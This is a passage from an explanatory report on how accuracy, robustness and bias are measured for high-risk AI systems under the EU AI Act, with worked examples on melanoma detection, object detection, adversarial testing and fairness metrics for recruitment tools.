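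The rule on unbalanced data rightly addresses the melanoma problem, but the general clause does not say how to weight the results for each class. Suppose a tester calculates recall separately for people with and without melanoma, then weights each result by the size of the group. The program that always answers "no" gets 0% for people with melanoma and 100% for people without it, so its weighted average is 99.8%, the same as its accuracy. A stricter version would forbid weighting by class size when the rare class is the one that matters.

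CEN also cautions that the scores are "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and do not by themselves guarantee stable performance wherever people use the system. Article 15, by contrast, requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle. The draft distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which scores a model on labelled data, from extrinsic evaluation, which examines its effect in use, such as safer driving. It also distinguishes tests of one component from tests of the whole system. However, it specifies only automated methods, so a hospital that wants to know whether doctors make better decisions with a detector needs a different kind of study.

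The draft is unfinished. The clause on one tracking metric still has a placeholder for the number of error types it combines ("X key types of errors"), and according to a note, a later version is meant to list the metrics in a more meaningful order. The table of contents has no Annex Z, the annex that must link a harmonised standard to the Act, so the draft could not give a presumption of conformity in this form. Its catalogue entry gives 3 March 2027 as the publication date, three days after the Commission's request expires.

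### Settings that change the score

Some metrics depend on settings that the tester must choose. In object detection, a system draws a box around each object it finds, and the tester compares it with a box that a person has drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. The tester then picks a value above which the match counts as correct. CEN describes 0.5 as typical but does not require it.

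Suppose the predicted box and the real object's box are both squares 100 pixels wide, and the predicted one is 30 pixels too far to the right. They share 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54. The prediction counts as correct if the minimum IoU is 0.5, but as two errors if the minimum is 0.75, because the real object is then counted as missed and the predicted box as a false alarm.

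The effect on a whole test can be large. The draft defines detection accuracy as TP / (TP + FN + FP). Suppose a system draws 100 boxes for 100 pedestrians. Sixty fit almost perfectly, 30 are displaced as in the example, and 10 contain no pedestrian.

| Minimum IoU | TP | FN | FP | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 43% |

Both results are correct, because how closely the box must fit depends on the task. A slightly displaced box may be good enough if the system only has to make a car brake, but a robot that has to grasp an object needs a tighter fit.

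Expected calibration error (ECE) has a setting that is harder to justify by the system's purpose. It measures whether a system's confidence is deserved. When a detector gives its verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. The tester sorts the predictions into equally wide ranges of confidence, called bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

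ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of predictions, and nₘ is the number in bin m. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions with 65% confidence and 100 with 95% confidence, and gets 80 of each hundred right. Its confidence is 15 points too low in the first group and 15 points too high in the second. With ten bins, the groups fall into separate bins, so the ECE is 0.15. With two bins, both groups fall between 50% and 100%. Their average confidence is then 80%, which matches the share of correct answers, so the wider bins give an ECE of zero and make the system appear perfectly calibrated.

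CEN says that testers "shall" state the number of bins, but this instruction is in a note, and under the usual drafting rules for standards, notes cannot contain requirements. The instruction could easily be moved into the main text. Auditors could then repeat a provider's calculation, but two providers' figures would not be comparable unless the standard also fixed the number of bins or required results for several different numbers.

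### Standards for other systems

Only some of the systems on the AI Act's high-risk list use computer vision. The prEN 18281 entry for the most familiar metrics (accuracy, precision, recall and F1) contains no formulas and refers to ISO/IEC 4213 instead.

The published edition of that text is ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a technical specification that covers only classification, the sorting of cases into categories. Its planned successor is ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*. Regression predicts a quantity, such as the size of an insurance claim, while clustering groups similar cases without predefined labels. The successor was registered as a draft on 29 May 2026. prEN 18281 lists the 2022 edition among its references, but its clauses cite an undated future edition, so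 its definition of accuracy depends partly on a text that could still change.

ISO/IEC 23282 defines ways to evaluate systems that analyse or generate language, explains how to choose and interpret them, and sets requirements for calculating the metrics and for the resources involved. Its official summary is almost identical to that of prEN 18281, its counterpart for images. In February 2026 ETUC reported that members had approved the draft of ISO/IEC 23282 with comments. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July.

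A recruitment tool that reads CVs and returns a yes or no would probably need both ISO/IEC texts, because it processes language and sorts people into classes. If it also writes an assessment of each applicant, evaluation becomes harder because many different assessments could be acceptable. A fluent assessment might also contain a false statement about somebody's career, which counting matches with a reference answer would miss. ETUC also reported that ISO/IEC 26200, a new international project on testing large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), was at the very start of its development.

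The general accuracy standard that the Commission ordered is to be prEN 18229-4, not one of these texts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's project register, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date, assigns the project to the JTC 21 working group on foundational and societal aspects, and lists no published draft. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is to provide terms, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

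Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues said its predecessor, the joint draft on accuracy and robustness, covered how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. They expected it to set a procedure and leave the difficult judgements to providers and ultimately to the authorities. Their prediction is plausible because it matches the Commission's order and the JRC's view of what a general standard can do.

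prEN 18281 still uses the joint draft's old number, so it now sends readers who want to know about robustness to the part on transparency.

For vision systems, Part 4 might in turn refer to prEN 18281, which refers to ISO/IEC 4213 for accuracy. The Commission told the drafters to avoid such chains of references. They could shorten this one by copying the four basic formulas into prEN 18281.

Until Part 4 is ready, providers can use national guidance. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a non-binding guide to accuracy with two worked cases: a system that detects false reports and one that helps decide on promotions at work. The guide treats the choice of metric separately from the choice of target function, the quantity that the system optimises during training. The two can differ, so a provider may train a promotion system to minimise its average error and then find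 that its recall is lower than the provider promised customers.

### What the test data represent

A metric describes performance on a particular set of test data. If the melanoma detector moves from the general population to a specialist clinic where 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, its sensitivity and specificity might stay at 90% and 95%. It would then find 90 melanomas and raise 45 false alarms, so its precision would be 67%, compared with 3.5% in the general population with the same software. Sensitivity may also change, because patients at a clinic can have more advanced or more unusual tumours. A provider that tests on clinic patients and sells to the general public could therefore mislead buyers by declaring a figure that is correct only for its test data.

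CEN's draft recommends that test data be statistically representative of real operating conditions, have an "appropriate" balance of classes and conditions, and carry consistent, validated labels. Representativeness and balance can conflict. Melanoma is rare, so a representative test set contains very few cases, and adding enough to match the number of healthy people makes the set unrepresentative. Testers can measure sensitivity and specificity on a balanced set and then calculate precision for the real share of cases. Readers need to know that the precision was calculated this way.

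Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat the choice of test data as a value judgement, because it determines whose results the score reflects. The usual method is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test sets. This is difficult with many characteristics. Two sexes, five age bands and six skin types give 60 combinations. If the 200 melanoma patients in the example were spread evenly, each combination would have three or four cases, too few to measure recall usefully. Developers may then match the proportions for each characteristic separately. The test set can then have the right numbers of women, older people and people with dark skin but very few older women with dark skin, so errors that affect this subgroup could go unnoticed.

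Some relevant characteristics are less obvious. Images from different cameras may differ in ways that affect the result, and some moles are much harder to judge than others. If one image of a patient goes into the training data and another into the test data, the score partly reflects how well the system handles patients it was trained on. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set avoids this and gives a better estimate of accuracy on new patients, but makes it harder to balance features of the individual images, such as the camera.

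Even a well-chosen sample leaves some uncertainty. If a detector finds 180 of 200 melanomas, its measured recall is 90%, plus or minus roughly four percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. With only 20 melanomas, the margin would be about three times as wide. Developers often estimate this margin by drawing many new test sets at random from the original one and seeing how much the score varies, a method called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping captures only variation that the data contain. If the original set has no images of dark skin, redrawing from it can't show how the detector performs on dark skin.

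The draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, is meant to make some of this checkable. According to ETUC, it covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology, from design choices to collection and preparation. It defines ways to measure how relevant, correct, representative and complete the data are. Experts reviewed the draft in January 2026 and were still changing it in February. The JRC wants the standards on data to list metrics, give explicit criteria for choosing among them, and describe the evidence providers need to support their choice. For the melanoma detector, that evidence might compare the patients in the test set with those in the places where the provider intends to sell the detector.

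### The benchmarks the Commission should encourage

Providers that apply the same formula to different test data can produce accuracy figures that are not comparable. A benchmark addresses this by fixing the data and the task as well as the metric. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage such benchmarks, but only "as appropriate".

Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions the EU's laws on weighing and measuring instruments in connection with measuring accuracy. The comparison is useful but limited, because some AI systems have no equivalent of the reference weight that an inspector uses to check a shop's scales. A recruitment tool has none if its labels come from earlier recruiters' decisions. Melanoma detection is closer to the scales because a laboratory can examine the tissue, though usually only for moles that a doctor had reason to remove.

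The instruction seems to have had little effect so far. In April 2026, 20 months after the Act entered into force, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it remained uncertain whether such benchmarks were being developed and what form they would take. They also questioned how well a benchmark could deal with differences in context and values between fields. This is a stronger objection to a single benchmark for all high-risk systems than to one for a narrow task with a clear reference, such as recognising melanoma in photographs from a given type of camera.

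Without a common test, a hospital might compare a detector with a recall of 90% declared in its instructions to a rival with a declared recall of 85%. If the rival's provider tested on harder images, the rival could be the better detector.

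## How robustness is measured

A melanoma detector with a recall of 90% finds nine in ten melanomas. Robustness concerns, for example, whether it still finds that many after a hospital replaces its cameras. ISO/IEC (2021), Part 1 of the 24029 series, deals with neural networks (the trained models behind most image and language systems) and defined robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system can meet that definition literally, since no detector works with its lens covered, so a tester has to begin by specifying the circumstances.

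### Robustness of what, and to what

To make robustness testable, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask in *Lost in Vagueness* which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes to the input, called perturbations, it must withstand. The tester also needs a limit on how far performance may drop, which should be tighter where errors do more harm.

Which metric has to stay stable depends, like the choice of an accuracy metric, on which errors matter. In a video filter for children, precision has to stay high, because showing one harmful film is worse than blocking several harmless ones. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust on one metric than on another. Suppose, for example, that the new cameras reduce the number of melanomas the detector finds among 100,000 people from 180 to 90 and leave the false alarms unchanged. Recall falls by 45 percentage points,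 but accuracy falls only from 94.99% to 94.90%, so a provider that measured robustness by accuracy could report that the detector was almost unaffected.

Robustness can be measured against two kinds of perturbation. Natural perturbations are unintended, such as noise in a recording, a new X-ray machine, or a gradual change in the data a system receives (drift). The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices and cheap microphones are difficulties within the system's intended domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. Even a different mix of ordinary cases can matter, so a system tested on equal numbers of men and women may score differently where 80% of the speakers are men.

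Someone can also deliberately alter an input in a way that causes an error. The change may be too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers exposed a kidney cancer model to six types of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies compared AUROC before and after the inputs changed, but the tests otherwise had little in common. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context call for very different assessments. The contrast probably also reflects what each research team wanted to study. A hospital would want to know how the kidney cancer model performs on another laboratory's slides, however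 well it resists attacks.

### The boundary with cybersecurity

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both unintended errors and deliberate attacks, but Nolte and colleagues show that the AI Act covers the errors in Article 15(4), on robustness, and the attacks in Article 15(5), on cybersecurity. Most of what researchers call adversarial robustness is therefore cybersecurity under the Act.

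EU texts do not separate robustness from cybersecurity consistently. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI placed resistance to attacks under "technical robustness", and Recital 27 of the AI Act still uses the term that way. The EU's Cybersecurity Act also counts accidental events among cyber threats. A certificate under that law can give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, although the two laws define cybersecurity differently.

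The European standards follow the split. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft, supports Article 15(5) and entered enquiry on 7 May 2026. Its clauses on adversarial testing cover how to choose relevant attacks, how to design the tests and how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Another clause covers acceptance criteria. The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

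ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, by contrast, counts adversarial robustness as part of robustness, so a provider that applies all of it collects evidence for two paragraphs of the Act. That may be sensible, because it is awkward to divide tests by the cause of a failure. Suppose a patch of dirt makes a camera misread a road sign, and a vandal's sticker of the same shape and colour has the same effect. The images are identical, but dividing by cause makes the dirt a robustness problem and the sticker a cybersecurity problem. A deliberate search for harmful inputs can help with both, since it may also find a combination of angle and light that could occur by chance.

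The Act also sets different levels of resilience for errors and attacks. For errors, it requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and also says systems must be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by reading the stricter phrase as an explanation of what "appropriate" means here. Against attacks, systems need only be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues think this slightly lower standard makes sense because a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers.

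They add that providers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and balance robustness against other requirements, and that the Act accepts some remaining risk. These qualifications bring "as possible" much closer in meaning to "appropriate", and neither term sets a number. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions from November 2026, includes one about what numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness.

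### From a drop in performance to robust accuracy

The simplest measure in the draft of Part 3 is a subtraction:

performance drop = performance on normal data − performance on perturbed data

A system counts as robust if its score drops by less than a set limit between the two test conditions. A poor system can pass this test. If the limit is three percentage points, a system that falls from 95% to 90% fails, while one that falls from 60% to 59% passes, although it is much worse under both conditions. Buyers need both scores as well as the difference.

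Another measure is the share of tests that a system fails. A tester might swap neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors and count how often the system's answer changes. AESIA, the Spanish agency, describes a similar test for the false-report detector that also appears in its accuracy guide. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random and checks how much the output varies. In a 200-word report, that means ten replacements, and one of them could remove a "not" or change who did what, in which case a different verdict might be correct. The test measures robustness only if the changes to the text leave the right answer the same.

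Robust accuracy is stricter than either measure. It is the share of test cases that a system answers correctly for every perturbation within a set size:

robust accuracy = (1 / n) × Σ 1[ f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with d(x′, xᵢ) ≤ ε ]

Here n is the number of test cases, xᵢ is an original input and yᵢ its correct answer. The system's answer to a perturbed version x′ is f(x′), d measures how far that version is from the original, and ε is the largest distance allowed. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 if the system gets every permitted version right, and as 0 otherwise.

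The original input is a permitted version, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Raising ε can only lower the score or leave it the same. Like ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy can be high even when a program misses every important case, if those cases are rare. A program that always answers "no melanoma" gives the same answer however the input is altered, so its robust accuracy across the general population is 99.8%.

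Testers cannot check every permitted version of an input. If each pixel in a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can become up to two shades lighter or darker, each has five possible values, and the image has 5 to the power of 10,000 versions, a number with almost 7,000 digits. Testers therefore estimate robust accuracy, often with an automated search for errors. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popular use of the term to researchers who defined it as accuracy under one particular type of attack, so "robust accuracy" can mean either the property itself or the result of one attempt to measure it.

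### Trials, proofs and statistics

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 gives an overview of empirical, formal and statistical methods. Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full international standard, covers formal proof. Part 3 covers statistical methods and is still a draft. The British standards body, BSI, issued the draft on 2 February 2026 (*BS ISO/IEC 24029-3*, 2026).

| Family | What it takes in | What it yields | What it cannot show |
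|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical methods (Part 1) | Field trials, benchmarks, expert judgement | A judgement on behaviour in the scenarios tried | Behaviour in other scenarios; another assessor may also judge differently |
| Formal proof (Parts 1 and 2) | A mathematical description of the network, a limited set of inputs and an exact requirement | A proof, a counterexample or no conclusion | Anything outside the stated set of inputs |
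| Statistical methods (Parts 1 and 3) | Normal and perturbed test data, a metric and a threshold | A performance drop, a failure rate or an estimated probability of failure | That no untested input causes an error |

Field trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as nurses holding a camera at an unexpected angle. Part 1 recommends combining field trials with statistical tests, because the trials involve subjective judgement and another team may not be able to reproduce them.

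For a formal proof, an engineer describes the network as a mathematical function and states a requirement, for example that the network must still label a picture of a car as "car" when the picture is rotated by up to five degrees. A program then tries to prove the requirement or find an exception. Most such proofs are local, which means they cover only small variations of one test image. Global proofs cover all possible inputs. They are more practical when each input has a clear meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, than when the inputs are millions of pixels. Proofs for large networks can also require too much computation. ISO/IEC singles out transformers, the type of network behind large language models, as posing many challenges for proof.

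Statistical methods can explore far more of the conditions a system will encounter. The draft of Part 3 requires testers to examine perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, such as poor light together with a dirty lens. They must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it. However, a developer that sets no threshold at the start of a project may set one later in light of the system's baseline performance, and can therefore choose one it expects the system to pass.

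CEN and CENELEC have adopted Part 1, but it only gives background on methods. Tamponi and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the two organisations had not yet adopted Part 2. The series also doesn't cover systems without neural networks, such as decision trees.

### One system with three scores

In an invented example, a provider tests a classifier on 1,000 images, changing each pixel by no more than a fixed small amount. An image passes if the classifier gives the correct answer in every test.

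| Method | Images that pass | Reported figure | Relation to robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 100 copies of each image | 900 | 90% | Upper limit |
| Deliberate search for errors | 600 | 60% | Tighter upper limit |
| Formal proof | 520 | 52% | Lower limit |

The true robust accuracy is somewhere between 52% and 60%, because for 80 images the search found no error and the proof program reached no conclusion. If the law required 85%, the system would pass the noise test and fail the other two. If it required 55%, the search would suggest a pass, but the proof would not confirm it.

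Random noise gives the highest figure because it easily misses rare errors. If one permitted version in 10,000 makes the classifier fail, a test of 100 random copies has a 99% chance of missing it. If the noise resembles what real cameras produce, the 90% still helps estimate how often ordinary faults will cause errors, a central concern of Article 15(4). The search is more informative for Article 15(5) because an attacker needs only one harmful version and will look for it.

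### Weak tests and lucky models

Published robustness scores have often been too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used a fixed set of attacks, with no settings for the tester to adjust, to retest more than 50 models from recent research papers. In all cases but one, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

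Some defences seemed more robust than they were because the attacks used to test them were poorly adjusted, or because the defences hid the signals attacks use to find errors without removing the errors. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that later researchers found the same masking in a well-established training method under certain settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) adds that many assessments rely on unverified software and give different attacks unequal amounts of computing power.

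A less thorough test does not always distort the result much. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the usual test images and cut the search from 100 steps to 40, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on a public leaderboard. On the same images, however, a weaker search can miss mistakes but cannot add them, so it can only overstate robustness, and a provider just below a threshold would gain from using one.

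Proofs, by contrast, tend to understate robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as rigorous but often conservative. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of systems that detect break-ins to computer networks, the score under attack exceeded the proved figure in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the researchers calculated the score under attack only from cases the system had originally got right, but the proved figure from all cases. If the invented classifier got 950 of its original images right, the 600 that survived the search are 60% of all images but 63% of those 950.

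The study used randomised smoothing, a common way of obtaining guarantees for large models. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's majority answer. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the guarantee is probabilistic. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed system, not to the original model, so a provider that certifies the smoothed system but sells the original has no proof for its product.

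Even when a proof of robustness is valid, the result may depend on chance in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The share of cases proved robust varied by more than the improvements reported in recent papers. A model that outperforms others on one test set may also lose its lead on another. If a provider retrains its system every few months, last year's proof is therefore poor evidence about this year's model.

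Making a model more robust may also reduce its ordinary accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes cases where a model scores very well by combining many weak clues, but any robust model must ignore those clues and therefore scores lower. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the two goals generally conflict. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both and, where they conflict, leaves the provider to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

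### Systems in use and feedback loops

These scores describe a model, but the Act regulates the whole system. If a melanoma detector detects that a photograph is blurred and passes it to a doctor, the patient is safer even though the model is no better at reading blurred photographs. The draft of Part 3 allows for this by letting testers measure how well a system detects unusual inputs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists further system-level checks, such as deliberately causing faults to see whether the system recovers. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component and then combine the results.

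The Act requires "consistent" performance throughout the lifecycle but does not define the term. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance in the score over time. A slow, steady decline can have low variance too, so an assessor should also look at the direction of change. The draft of Part 3 requires the organisation to regularly collect data from actual use and retest the system against the original thresholds, more often where the risks are higher.

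When a system keeps learning after sale, its biased outputs can influence its later inputs. Article 15 requires providers to limit such feedback loops "as far as possible". Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one district. Because they receive no loans, they never produce the repayment records that would reveal the error. The system then learns from records that include the bad loans it approved but not the good ones it refused, so its measured accuracy may improve even though the error remains.

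For networks that keep learning, the draft of Part 3 requires tests on both the earlier and the updated data. These tests would show whether the credit system had become worse at assessing the people it used to assess well. They might not expose the feedback loop, because rejected applicants could be missing from both datasets. The bank would need evidence from outside the loop, which it could get, for instance, by lending small sums to randomly chosen applicants whom the system would reject.

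The rule mentions only systems that continue to learn, but Nolte and colleagues note that a fixed model can also change its surroundings. If applicants discover which phrases a recruitment tool scores highly, they will rewrite their CVs, and the tool will then process different data from those in its original test. They conclude that the tool's provider may still have to address this feedback loop under the general duty of consistent accuracy.

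### One general standard or many specific ones

The European standard on robustness is planned as prEN 18229-5. DIN lists the same start date, 4 August 2026, and the same working group for it as for the part on accuracy, but its entry contains no summary or text. *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry from ISS, Serbia's standards body, shows that comments on the earlier joint draft closed on 6 January 2026. It describes the framework's requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning they apply across sectors.

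The JRC favours this approach, with a small number of horizontal requirements and rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. One text is easier to maintain than a dozen, and it also covers new uses that no sector committee has considered. Separate standards for medicine, recruitment, credit and policing would also need many more experts. JTC 21 was "urgently looking for experts" for the general framework alone, according to StandICT.eu's undated call, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*.

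The JRC also expects these general requirements to be prescriptive enough to guide the choice of tests, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. A text that suits every system may leave providers so much room for interpretation that they comply only superficially. They propose keeping general standards for principles and terms, and adding domain standards that list the relevant perturbations. They also suggest a shared repository of methods that providers could help to update. The Commission's request leaves room for domain standards, since it allows specifications for particular uses.

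The case for field-specific standards is strongest for the list of perturbations to test. For computed tomography, that list might include the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose. For a recruitment tool, it might include spelling mistakes, unusual page layouts and translated job titles. An expert in one field could not be expected to write the list for the other, and a general instruction to test "relevant" changes would not help either of them.

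Methods for calculating and reporting results depend much less on the sector. A general standard could require every provider to state the perturbation and its maximum size, the test method, the effort spent looking for errors and the cases included in the percentage. If a robustness figure of 90% came from a test with random noise, a buyer would then at least know that.

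## How bias is measured

A recruitment tool can be accurate and robust overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group of applicants. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't specify a fairness metric for comparing how a system treats different groups. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls this gap critical because researchers have proposed several competing criteria of fairness and the Act gives no guidance on them.

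A system's outputs can also be more biased than its data. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) gives the example of a model that can turn a dataset of 60% men and 40% women into outputs split 80% to 20%. Examining the data alone would not reveal this larger imbalance.

### Four ways to compare two groups

The ISO/IEC text, TR 24027, is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of people, groups or objects. This definition is broad enough to cover a tool that prefers qualified applicants, so the report distinguishes unwanted bias from the kind a system needs to do its job. It does not define fairness, because views of what is fair vary between cultures, generations and political opinions.

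It does define four fairness metrics. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the tool selects a person, and Y = 1 means the test data label the person as qualified. G is the person's group, and m and n are any two groups. The vertical bar means "given that".

- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | G = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = n). The tool selects the same share of each group.
- **Equality of opportunity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = n). It selects the same share of the qualified people in each group (the true positive rate, or recall).
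- **Predictive equality:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = n). It selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group (the false positive rate).
- **Equalised odds:** both the true positive rate and the false positive rate are the same in each group.

A hypothetical employer has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. In the test data, 250 applicants from group A and 125 from group B are labelled as qualified. A perfect selector picks exactly those 375 people. The last column of the table shows what happens if the employer raises group B's selection rate to match group A's.

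| | Group A | Group B, perfect selector | Group B, raised to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 250 of 250 | 125 of 125 | 125 of 125 |
| Unqualified people selected | 0 of 250 | 0 of 375 | 125 of 375 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The perfect selector makes no mistakes. It fails demographic parity but passes the other three tests. Raising group B's selection rate to 50% achieves demographic parity, but it means selecting 125 unqualified people. The false positive rate is then 33% in group B and 0% in group A, so the selector fails predictive equality and equalised odds.

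The employer could also equalise the selection rates by cutting group A's to 25%. It would then reject 125 qualified people from group A, and that group's true positive rate would fall to 50% while group B's stayed at 100%. Demographic parity does not distinguish this remedy from the first, which would instead lead the employer to make 125 poor choices.

The example's apparent case against demographic parity depends on the labels being right. Suppose group B actually had 250 qualified applicants, and past recruiters wrongly labelled half of them as unqualified. The "perfect" selector would then reject 125 qualified people from group B. Its true positive rate for the group would really be 50%, but the measured rate would still be 100%. Equality of opportunity, predictive equality and equalised odds all depend on the labels being correct, so none of them can reveal this error. Demographic parity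 does not use the labels, and the gap between selection rates of 50% and 25% would at least prompt somebody to ask where the labels came from.

A provider therefore has good reason to compare error rates across groups if it trusts its labels, and to also compare selection rates if it doubts them. Either choice can mislead. ISO/IEC warns, for example, that demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups) does not guarantee equally good predictions for each group.

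A tool can also pass all four tests and be useless. If it rejects everybody, every rate is zero in every group. ISO/IEC gives a policy of rejecting all candidates as its example of a system that is unbiased but that qualified people would consider unfair.

### Why no tool can meet every measure

Real tools make mistakes, but a tool can still satisfy equalised odds exactly if, for example, it selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in each group.

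| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 200 of 250 | 100 of 125 |
| Unqualified people selected | 50 of 250 | 75 of 375 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% |

The selection rates still differ, and simple algebra shows why. A group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and p is the share of the group with the label "qualified", also called the base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, then:

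difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (p of group A − p of group B)

In this example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percentage points. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a coin toss would.

The precision row shows another conflict. A person on the tool's list has an 80% chance of being qualified if they are from group A, but only a 57% chance if they are from group B. An employer might learn to distrust the tool's recommendations for group B, even though its error rates are the same for both groups. Equal precision, or "predictive parity", is not among the four metrics in TR 24027, but it is central to the best-known impossibility results.

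Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, studied tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. She showed that the quantities in such a test are tied together:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The formula follows from counting false positives both as a share of the unqualified people and as a share of the people selected. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and TPR, the right-hand side differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. To bring precision in group B up to 80% without lowering its TPR, the recruitment tool could select only 25 of the group's 375 unqualified people. The false positive rate would then be about 7% for group B and 20% for group A.

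*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for three conditions on risk scores. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% turn out to be positive cases. The average score of the positive cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of the negative cases. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

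These results assume that base rates differ, that the tool makes errors, and that the labels are a sound basis for counting those errors. They do not show that fairness is impossible, and they give no reason to prefer one metric over another. The conflict also shrinks as the base rates get closer. With base rates of 26% and 25% instead of 50% and 25%, the same tool's selection rates would differ by 0.6 percentage points, which few people would worry about. If a provider reports the base rates with its fairness scores, readers can see how much conflict was unavoidable.

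*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that hiring systems often combine components from several vendors, each of which may have optimised its part for a different metric. Suppose two groups have 500 applicants each, with 250 qualified in group A and 125 in group B. The first component satisfies demographic parity by shortlisting half of each group, which gives 250 qualified people from group A, and 125 qualified and 125 unqualified people from group B. The second satisfies equalised odds by keeping 80% of the qualified people it receives and 20% of the unqualified, regardless of group. The combined system selects 200 people from group A and 125 from group B, so it fails demographic parity. It also fails equalised odds, because its false positive rate is zero for group A and about 7% for group B.

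The study recommends that vendors disclose which definition of fairness they used and what it is incompatible with, and that someone audit the whole system before deployment and again after updates. The AI Act's amended Article 25 offers some support by requiring a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover fairness metrics, but only if the provider asks for them.

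### Groups, gaps and the procedure for testing

A provider that has chosen a metric still has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow. TR 24027 calls the permitted gap "delta". It gives no value for delta but recommends setting one before testing, along with the groups and the reasons for the metric.

When delta is small, a tool that works equally well for both groups can fail the test by chance. If the recruitment tool's true positive rate really is 80% in both groups, a test with 250 qualified people from group A and 125 from group B will rarely show exactly 80% for each. With a delta of five percentage points, the tool would fail about a quarter of the time. A provider could respond by testing more people or by allowing a wider gap, which costs less.

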